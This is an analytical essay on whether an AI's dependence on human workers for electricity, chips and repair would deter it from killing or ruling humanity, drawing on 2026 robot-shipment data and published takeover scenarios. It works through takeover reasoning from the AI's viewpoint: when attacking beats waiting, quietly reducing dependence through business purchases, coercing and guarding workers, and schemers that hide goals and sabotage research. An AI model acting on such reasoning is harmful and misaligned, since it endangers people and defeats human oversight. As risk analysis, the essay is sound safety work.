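The first premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This means an AI could try to stay switched on without fearing death. Philosophers disagree about how far this idea holds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the informal arguments unpersuasive, and says a growing number of theorists have therefore tried to prove mathematically that AIs will seek power. If the sceptics are right, dependence on people would restrain an AI less, but the AI would also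 have less reason to attack anyone.

The second premise is true of AI in 2026, but it does not mean that an AI must replace every worker before it attacks. It would need only enough electricity and repairs to keep running until it could replace the remaining workers, and enough confidence in that plan to risk its future on it.

### Four objections

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to run power stations and factories after the people had gone, but argues that the AI could not be confident of skills it had never tested. Robots with excellent hands would not be enough, since most people have excellent hands and cannot do an electrician's job. Without general-purpose robots, the AI would also lack the necessary dexterity.

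The AI could practise doing without people beforehand. AI Impacts replies that people would notice, because an AI can hide its goals much more easily than it can hide a chip factory or a private power grid. This is the weakest of the replies, because the AI would not have to hide its practice if companies paid for it. Grid operators and chipmakers want more automation, and they would treat each success as a good product. AI Impacts says it would be obviously dangerous to ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself, but companies could hand over the tasks one at a time without anyone asking for that or considering the tasks together. Without robots, the AI still could not practise the manual work, where a failure is most likely to shut it down.

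An AI might also enslave or persuade the workers it needs. AI Impacts thinks this could work if all of them cooperated, but that getting them to do so would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI chose itself. The workers live in many countries and disagree about politics and religion. This is a good reply if the AI needs tens of millions of workers, but it gets weaker as the number falls. Cotra and Lee discussed how the number might fall. Cotra imagined people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do, so they would not need to be specialists. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hoped nobody would put up with it.

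Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also lack the motive usually proposed for killing everyone, which is to gain lasting control of resources. But it concedes that some people commit murder-suicide, and that an AI might do the same.

Steven Byrnes agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for more than zero days, and thought it was an interesting question how many more. But Byrnes thought the AI Impacts post overlooked obvious partial solutions because it was not written from the viewpoint of an AI that badly wanted to solve this problem. Byrnes suggested starting with a person who has the kind of influence that people might give AIs in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do now to help an AI keep running without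 people.

Ordinary business purchases could probably reduce an AI's dependence on people quite a lot. A finance chief could approve a solar farm with batteries, a large stock of spare parts, and a contract for remotely operated maintenance machines. Colleagues would see these as sensible protection against blackouts. None of these purchases would make the AI self-sufficient, and people would have to install all of them. But they could extend its survival from a few days to months, and an AI advising many companies could recommend them to each one. Byrnes's criticism shows that the obstacles are less fixed than the post suggests, though it does not refute the argument.

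### Cases the argument leaves out

Some goals do not require the AI to survive its attack. If an AI's only goal were to minimise the global warming that people cause, killing everyone would achieve most of it, and the AI would lose nothing by shutting down the next day. An AI that cared only about the next hour would not be deterred by a blackout next week, but it would also be less likely to attempt such a large attack. In a 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Joe Carlsmith points out that to have reason to seek power, an AI must care about a period long enough to gain that power and use it.

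An AI could also fail to recognize that it depends on people. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* called this the "nuclear meltdown" case, as opposed to nuclear war. The reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody told in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but nobody is left to answer and the phones no longer work.

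Another reader expected an AI capable of killing everyone to foresee such an obvious mistake, but admitted that AIs that were superhuman at narrow tasks have still failed in very inhuman ways. A slightly superhuman AI could easily be brilliant at virology but poor at judging how long a substation runs unattended. Even a model that correctly explains why it needs power-station workers might act as if it didn't, much as Mythos 5's answers differed from its behaviour in the replays of the July 2026 incident.

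An AI could cause a disaster by accident, without ever making the choice that the argument describes. It might bring down a power grid while trying to run it more cheaply, or give a president bad advice during a nuclear crisis. Its dependence on electricity would give it a reason to be careful only if it recognised the danger.

Dependence also does little to prevent harm that leaves the infrastructure working. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, and energy workers died at the same rate, about 68 million of the world's 76 million energy workers would survive. Illness and fear would keep many of them at home for a while, but most of the world's AI could probably keep running. Retaliation by the survivors would be a greater risk to an AI considering such an attack than a shortage of energy workers.

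A cult that used AI as a weapon to end the world would need the AI only until the attack was under way. A government has good reason to avoid a worldwide collapse, because its own population needs electricity and food, but it may still be willing to cause a collapse in an enemy country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people will probably be able to seize power with AI before AIs can seize it for themselves, because AIs would find it easier to help willing people who already have considerable power. Such people would not need to make the AI independent of human workers, because they would want the workers to obey them.

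### When striking beats waiting

Even an AI that wanted everyone dead and cared about surviving would have to decide when to act. Suppose it can either attack now or wait until robots can replace the people it needs. Attacking now is better for the AI if

p × q > w × r

Here p is the chance that an attack now would succeed, and q is the chance that the AI would then survive without people. On the right-hand side, w is the chance that the AI still has the opportunity to attack later, and r is the chance that the later attack would succeed. That side has no term for survival because the AI would have robots to maintain it by then.

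Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.1 and r is 0.9. Attacking now gives the AI a 5% chance of both winning and surviving. If w is 0.3, waiting gives it a 27% chance, so it should wait. If w is 0.05, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance, so it should attack. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the four.

For these values of p and r, the table shows how small w must be for attacking to be better. The last column assumes that the AI must wait ten years and has the same chance of losing its opportunity each year.

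| Chance of surviving without people (q) | Attack is better if w is below | Equivalent yearly risk of losing the opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | Above 41% |
| 10% | 5.6% | Above 25% |
| 50% | 28% | Above 12% |
| 90% | 50% | Above 7% |

An AI's incentive to wait depends heavily on how long the wait would be. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks AI could plausibly do without people in five to ten years. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee's median guess is 50 years. Over a 50-year wait with q at 10%, a yearly risk of about 6% would be enough to make attacking the better choice. Slow progress in robotics therefore keeps AI dependent on people for longer, but also gives an AI that expects to lose its chance less reason to wait.

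Several things could reduce w. Developers replace their best models within months, and a retired model can do nothing. A rival company's AI might take over first, or use its influence to stop anyone else from doing so. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an AI has a reason not to leave people alone for long, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Better computer security, vaccines and monitoring could remove the opportunity altogether, or only lower r.

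Being replaced would matter less to an AI if its successor had the same goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers how an early "schemer", an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, might benefit from its successors. They might happen to share its goals, reward it for helping them, or be loyal because it had secretly influenced their training. According to the post, the schemer couldn't depend on any of these. Two models trained differently could have quite different goals, and a schemer would struggle to control its successor's goals when the company had failed to control the schemer's.

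The same post describes a fictional AI in 2028 that wants to take over but never tries, because it sees no plan worth the risk of being caught. It does most of its work properly but quietly sabotages research that might expose it, and a more capable successor later takes over. The early AI holds back because it is weak, not because it depends on human workers. But the story illustrates why a company that saw only good behaviour would not know whether its AI was harmless or waiting.

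### Peaceful alternatives

The rule compares two kinds of attack and leaves out the option of never attacking. An AI might get some of what it wants by cooperating. If cooperation gives it a share s of what it would gain from a successful takeover, attacking now is better for it only if p × q is greater than s. In the example above, p × q was 5%, so cooperation worth a tenth as much as a successful takeover would be better for the AI than attacking now.

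Redwood Research proposes such arrangements for early AIs, by which it means AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A company would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would admit to its hidden goals, stop sabotaging research and reveal any security flaws it knew about. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its word. The main difficulty is that the AI has to trust people to pay, and no court would enforce its contract. If it thought the chance of payment was only 50%, the offer would have to be twice as large to be worth the same.

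In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI tries to take power depends not only on its odds of success but also on how satisfied it is with obeying, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could steal $10 million but would then have to live on the run, which would make the money worth less. Control of a planet would likewise be worth less to an AI if the power grid were failing.

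These considerations don't apply to an AI that can take over easily and by many methods, because it can ignore the consequences of failure and choose a method it doesn't mind. Much of the older writing on AI risk assumed such an AI, but a slightly superhuman AI without robots probably would not have so many easy options.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a more alarming result with a model in which an AI receives a fixed reward for every period it keeps running. People might shut it down for good in any period, and the AI can end that risk by seizing control, which carries a one-off penalty. If the AI values each period 1% less than the one before and has a 1% chance of being shut down in each, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward, while seizing control is worth about 99, minus the penalty. A far-sighted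 AI in this model would therefore confront people unless the penalty was very large.

But Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that the AI can run indefinitely afterwards. If the AI had only some chance of both, the 99 periods would shrink in proportion, and even a free attempt would need about a 51% chance to be worthwhile. With the 5% from the earlier example, seizing control would be worth about 5 periods, and cooperation would be far better. The model also considers only attacking at once or never attacking, on the grounds that delay only adds to the risk of shutdown. That makes sense if nothing else changes, but an AI that depends on people now and expects to have robots later has a reason to delay that the model leaves out.

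The risk of shutdown depends partly on what people do. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people will rationally want to switch off AIs with unwanted goals and replace them. They think this puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs some legal rights to change those incentives.

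Replacing suspect models quickly lowers w, which gives an AI with a real chance of success more reason to attack at once, but leaving the models running gives them time to wait for robots. Reducing p avoids this tradeoff, because an AI with almost no chance of success gains little by attacking, however soon it expects to be replaced. Good security and biological defences therefore help whether the AI would otherwise attack at once or wait.

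### Destroying everyone and seizing power

The decision rule gives a different result if the AI wants to rule people rather than kill them. An AI that seized power and kept the power stations staffed would not have to survive without people, so q would be close to 1. With the earlier values of p = 0.5, w = 0.3 and r = 0.9, seizing power now would succeed about 50% of the time, compared with 27% for waiting, so the AI ought to seize power immediately even though it ought to put off killing everyone. Its chance of success might be below 50%, because ruling people is harder in some ways than killing them, but acting now would still be better than waiting if that chance exceeded 27%.

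An AI that depends on people therefore has much more reason to avoid killing everyone than to avoid seizing power or killing a minority of them. One reader of the AI Impacts post expected that a greedy AI's quickest and least resource-intensive route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations. The AI could still kill everyone later. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over a country and builds robots before it releases biological weapons.

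Even the deterrent against total destruction weakens as machines take over more of the work. In the table, raising q from 10% to 90% raises the threshold for w from 5.6% to 50%, so an AI would attack in many situations where it would have waited at the lower q. An AI also might not need to be fully independent of people. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain that keeps AI running, find out how many people could die today without affecting it, and track how that number changes.

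## Taking power first and building robots with human labour

An AI that gained control while people still ran the power stations could get them to build robots, and dispense with the people only when the robots could do their work. The AI would then always have either human workers or robots. But it would have to keep control until the robots were built, which could take years. Three published scenarios follow roughly this order, though they differ on what people know and why they cooperate.

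### One country first

Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, tried to describe how AI could kill everyone if neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman intelligence is possible. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the AI first takes over one country, perhaps by secretly advising a politician who wins an election, running an electronic system of government or staging a military coup. It then builds a large robot industry there, and finally attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. Turchin thinks it would start with one country because a method that works in North Korea might fail in the United States, and taking over many governments at once would be hard.

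This plan needs much secrecy. Turchin expects nobody would welcome rule by an AI, so it would have to govern through human puppets. It would also have to hide the robot factories, perhaps underground, because other countries could bomb them before they were finished. Turchin guesses the building might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. Turchin also says the robot industry must grow to a size comparable to the world economy.

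These requirements conflict. If the country began with a twentieth of the world's output, its industry would have to grow 20-fold in a year, doubling about every 12 weeks. Foreign satellites would see the construction, and suppliers abroad would notice the orders. Turchin admits that hiding it could be difficult, and that the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries.

Getting people to obey is less of a problem, because only a few people at the top would have to know about the AI. Everyone else would go on obeying what looked like their own government. A slightly superhuman AI might manage this in a country where one leader holds most of the power and trusts the AI's advice, but it probably could not build a hidden industry on that scale in a year.

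### Robots built in the open

In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, the AI builds its robots openly. In one of the scenario's two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. With China only two months behind, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It might be able to stage a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it prefers to give useful advice and trade favours.

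In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about America. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of their work building factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor, which secretly inherits their goals. The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

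Only the AI's goals are secret here. The factories are legal, popular and profitable, like a public version of Karnofsky's "AI headquarters", and the workers come willingly. AI 2027 points out that its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and persuasion as a typical corporate lobbyist, and a slightly superhuman AI might well be that good.

The factories require much more. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field, and its designs are generations ahead of existing ones. The definition of slightly superhuman AI rules out this level of ability. With ordinary designs, the zones would take longer to build, and officials would have more time to discover what the AI wanted. The peace deal also depends on the two AIs building a successor that both can trust to keep the bargain, which nobody can do today.

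### A disease that makes people depend on AI

In the story told in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people cooperate with an AI called Sable because they are ill. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it. It earns and steals money, and a human helper sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Sable fears that somebody will build a rival AI. It wants to weaken people's control without wrecking the infrastructure it still needs, so it designs a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

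The disease starts like a mild cold and causes cancer about a month later. Existing cancer drugs are scarce and do not treat every type. A smaller version of Sable, which the public trusts, can design a treatment for each patient, so people devote every AI chip in the world to running it. After six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The cancers return a year later, and factories start building humanoid robots to replace the workers who die. Three years after its escape, Sable becomes superintelligent, invents nanotechnology and no longer needs humans.

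This is the only one of the three stories in which a global catastrophe comes before robots can replace people. Sable hides its part in the disease, but everyone knows how much they depend on its treatments. Fear of death is a stronger reason to cooperate than high pay, and Sable does not have to threaten anyone.

Sable does have to be extremely good at biology. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. Designing a disease is a different kind of problem. The disease would have to spread worldwide before doing its harm and leave enough of the workers Sable needs alive, and Sable could not test how it spread without releasing it. A slightly superhuman AI could not count on meeting these requirements, and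 a disease that behaved unexpectedly might kill the technicians the AI needed.

AI in Context retold the story in a video, with a Sable that was more like a scaled-up current model, and argues that such models might be enough to create a dangerous situation. That may be true of the escape, but it does not make the disease any easier to design. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present the details as a forecast. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version of events, and that they think an AI would have many other options.

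That defence works better for a superintelligence than for a weaker AI, which may not find another method when one fails. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, accepts that a general superintelligence could destroy humanity. But the reviewer expects current projects to produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects and far less capable in others.

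| | Turchin | AI 2027 | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI hides | Its rule over the country, and its factories | Its goals | Its escape, and its part in the disease |
| Why people cooperate | They think they are obeying their own government | Pay, trust and fear of a rival country | They need treatment |
| When mass death begins | After the robots are built | After the robots are built | Before, with a tenth of humanity |
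| Hardest part for a slightly superhuman AI | Building a huge industry secretly in about a year | Designing factories generations ahead of today's | Controlling what a new disease does |

### Handing over decisions voluntarily

People might also give AI control without any plot. If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you pick this setup?* describes a future in which AI improves gradually and takes on more and more of the economy. It often does things that nobody quite intended, and people work around the problems. Then, on an ordinary day, AIs become capable of cutting people out if they worked together.

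The RAND paper *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) suggests how to measure progress towards such a point. It looks at "decisive" coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if they agree. In the model, people can lose influence because fewer of them take part in decisions, because AIs gain a say, or because AIs choose which options people see.

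For example, suppose a board of nine people decides by majority vote, so any five of them can pass a motion. If four AIs that always vote together replace four of the members, they can pass a motion with the support of one person. The five remaining people still hold a majority, but they can outvote the AIs only if they all agree. If an AI also decides which proposals reach the board, it may get its way without voting.

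In the model, the process ends when one small group decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments set a minimum level of human participation in the most important decisions, and that organisations check whether they could still take decisions back from AI. The model gives governments and organisations something to measure, but it cannot show how quickly any real government is losing control.

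People could also find it hard to take back physical work from machines. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study robot safety, point out that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around machines. As this spreads, people forget how to do the work, or even how to supervise it. The three compare the result to cities built around cars, which planners have struggled for decades to change. If people could no longer run their power or food supply without AI, the legal right to overrule it would be of little use.

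A slightly superhuman AI would be capable enough to take this route. It would only need to be cheaper or better than the people it replaced, and every step could be legal and public. But the process would be slow and might not put any one AI in charge. Governments and companies would probably use several AIs with different goals, and might use some of them to check the others. An AI with hostile goals could still gain power by behaving well and accepting each new responsibility.

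### Human workers under AI direction

All of these routes include a period when AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how this might work. Workers would carry phones or wear other sensors so that an AI could watch them and advise them in real time. The AI could use the same data to reorganise whole factories, and could coordinate many people on complicated projects.

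Forethought, a research group, estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI took over desk jobs, the people who had done them could move into manual work, which might double output again. Multiplying the three factors, with the first set at 2, gives 12.

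A tenfold gain is probably too optimistic, because the factors may not simply multiply. The best firms often have better machines as well as better managers, and a bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks. People may also dislike having an AI watch their every movement. But even a doubling would help an AI build robots sooner.

Once robots could do all the work of making more robots, human labour would no longer limit growth. Forethought tentatively estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year, based on two calculations. First, American manufacturers' yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and good AI management might halve that. Second, a robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, though building new factories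 would make the real doubling time longer.

Both estimates assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies. The number of robots in the world, most of them simple industrial machines, most recently took six years to double.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global problems, Cotra predicted that AI would probably outdo the best experts at every remote task in the early 2030s. Cotra thinks these AIs could then use human labour to build machines for themselves, and might be able to run their own mines, chip factories and repairs within a year or two. Cotra expects this to be a goal whether people or AIs are in charge. Companies are already trying to build robots, so an AI might not have to seize power to get them.

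### A thousand workers or a million

An AI with willing workers would not need to threaten them. If it had to use force, the number of workers would matter a great deal, as Cotra points out. With one guard for every 20 workers, it would need 50 guards for a thousand workers and 50,000 for a million. Without robots, the guards would also have to be people, and the AI would have to keep them loyal.

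Even a thousand captives would be hard to keep secret. If each had a 1% chance of getting word out in a year, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The AI would need a friendly government, or enough power that being discovered would not matter.

In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee objects that a thousand workers would be far too few, because the work is spread around the world. Fifty guards could watch a thousand people in one compound but not at several hundred sites, where any group that stopped work might hold up everything that depended on it. Lee adds that if AI needed only a thousand workers, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

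Lee also hopes that people would refuse to spend their lives taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. They might well refuse if somebody described the job that way, but they would be less likely to refuse an attractive job whose purpose was hidden. Delivery drivers and warehouse staff already take instructions from software, and the workers in AI 2027 believe they are earning good money and helping their country.

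### Humanoid robots in late 2026

How long an AI would need these workers depends largely on how soon robots could replace them. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of over 38,000 (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

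Other firms' estimates differ. For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, while Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports an estimate of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. All the estimates show very fast growth.

Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 13% were for manufacturing, or about 2,900 robots in six months. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, perhaps because it counts robots that perform or greet customers as commercial.

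Robot hands are a particular weakness. People's Daily Online's *Getting a grip* (2026) describes a robot competition in Beijing in August where the winning pair fastened 18 screws in just under five minutes. That is almost 17 seconds a screw, whereas a factory worker with an electric screwdriver needs only a few. It is still an achievement, because the hands had to pick up the screwdriver, line it up with each screw and turn it.

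Robot hands also wear out quickly. *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes a robot company that had hands break after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. The hands' manufacturer called this an extreme case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in loaded tests. But an engineering manager at another company said that a warehouse robot grasps things 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, while leading hands last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that rate, these hands, which are simpler than the most dexterous ones, wear out in one to two months.

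A robot that needed two new hands every month would use 24 a year. If all 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 wore out hands at that rate, they would need about 912,000 replacements a year. People's Daily Online cites a forecast that Chinese companies will sell about 70,200 hands in 2026. Two-fingered grippers last much longer, but they cannot handle as many kinds of object. Prices for dexterous hands are falling, but Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that makers have yet to show the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

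Tesla has had similar trouble with its humanoid, Optimus. In October 2026 it announced that production had begun, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, put off deliveries to customers until about the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with hands, durability and AI. The first production line is designed to make a million robots a year, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). But each robot has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up the line. Musk said that making 20,000 robots a week was at least a year away.

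### Minds, bodies and repair

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within twenty and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

The forecast concerns a fairly modest kind of independence. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce something in an industry without people, however slowly and badly. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. AI that can barely sustain itself has reached adequacy in making AI, but it might still be much worse than people at many of the jobs involved.

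Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the AI that controls them, as it was with driverless cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robot bodies much more useful. Recent evidence partly supports this. Alt and colleagues report that AI models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar manipulation tasks, although one recent model can work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. A slightly superhuman AI might improve such models much faster than human researchers do.

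Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Walking and dancing are easier for robots than picking up something fragile, which requires exactly the right amount of force. Human hands contain many touch sensors, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that robots cannot yet collect the data they would need to learn human dexterity. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robotic hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle was knowledge or cost.

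Better software helps least with repair. A robot with a worn-out elbow motor has to go back to a workshop because it can't heal the way a cut finger does. Lee compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some ways but can't land on a branch or match a bird's energy efficiency. Machines made of steel and plastic might never match every ability of a living body. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other equipment to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

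Tesla's list of problems includes all three, so the evidence from 2026 does not settle the argument. The hands that wear out in a month or two are good evidence for Lee's concern about repair. But Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that this view was too pessimistic, and that rise seems to have begun.

### How fast the numbers could grow

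Cotra and Lee both think production tends to grow predictably once a robot is good enough to sell widely. If factories made 10,000 robots a year and doubled their output annually, they would make 10.24 million a year after ten years. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of workers. If the number is about 30 million, 10 million robots working around the clock could replace them, provided the robots were as capable as people and rarely broke down.

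Robot production in 2026 is already well above 10,000. TechNode cites a projection of 60,000 for the full year and 500,000 by 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. The table starts from 60,000 and shows when annual production would pass 10 million at different growth rates.

| Growth in production | First year above 10 million |
|---|---|
| 70% a year | 2036 |
| Doubling every year | 2034 |
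| Fourfold every year, roughly the rate in early 2026 | 2030 |

None of these rates is certain to last. Growth is easy when the starting number is small, and people will not buy 10 million dancing robots a year. Lee cites the delivery company Starship, whose small wheeled robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the interview. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon in most places. Lee expects that going from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more cheap, easily repaired ones will take 10 to 20 years.

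The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If factories make 10 million a year and each robot works for five years, the fleet will eventually reach 50 million. If each lasts a month, the fleet will never exceed about 830,000.

An AI that had already taken power would have to keep it throughout this period. If it had a 5% chance each year of losing control, to a rival AI or to people who found out what it was doing, its chance of still being in charge would be 77% after five years, 60% after ten, and about 8% after the fifty years of Lee's median forecast.
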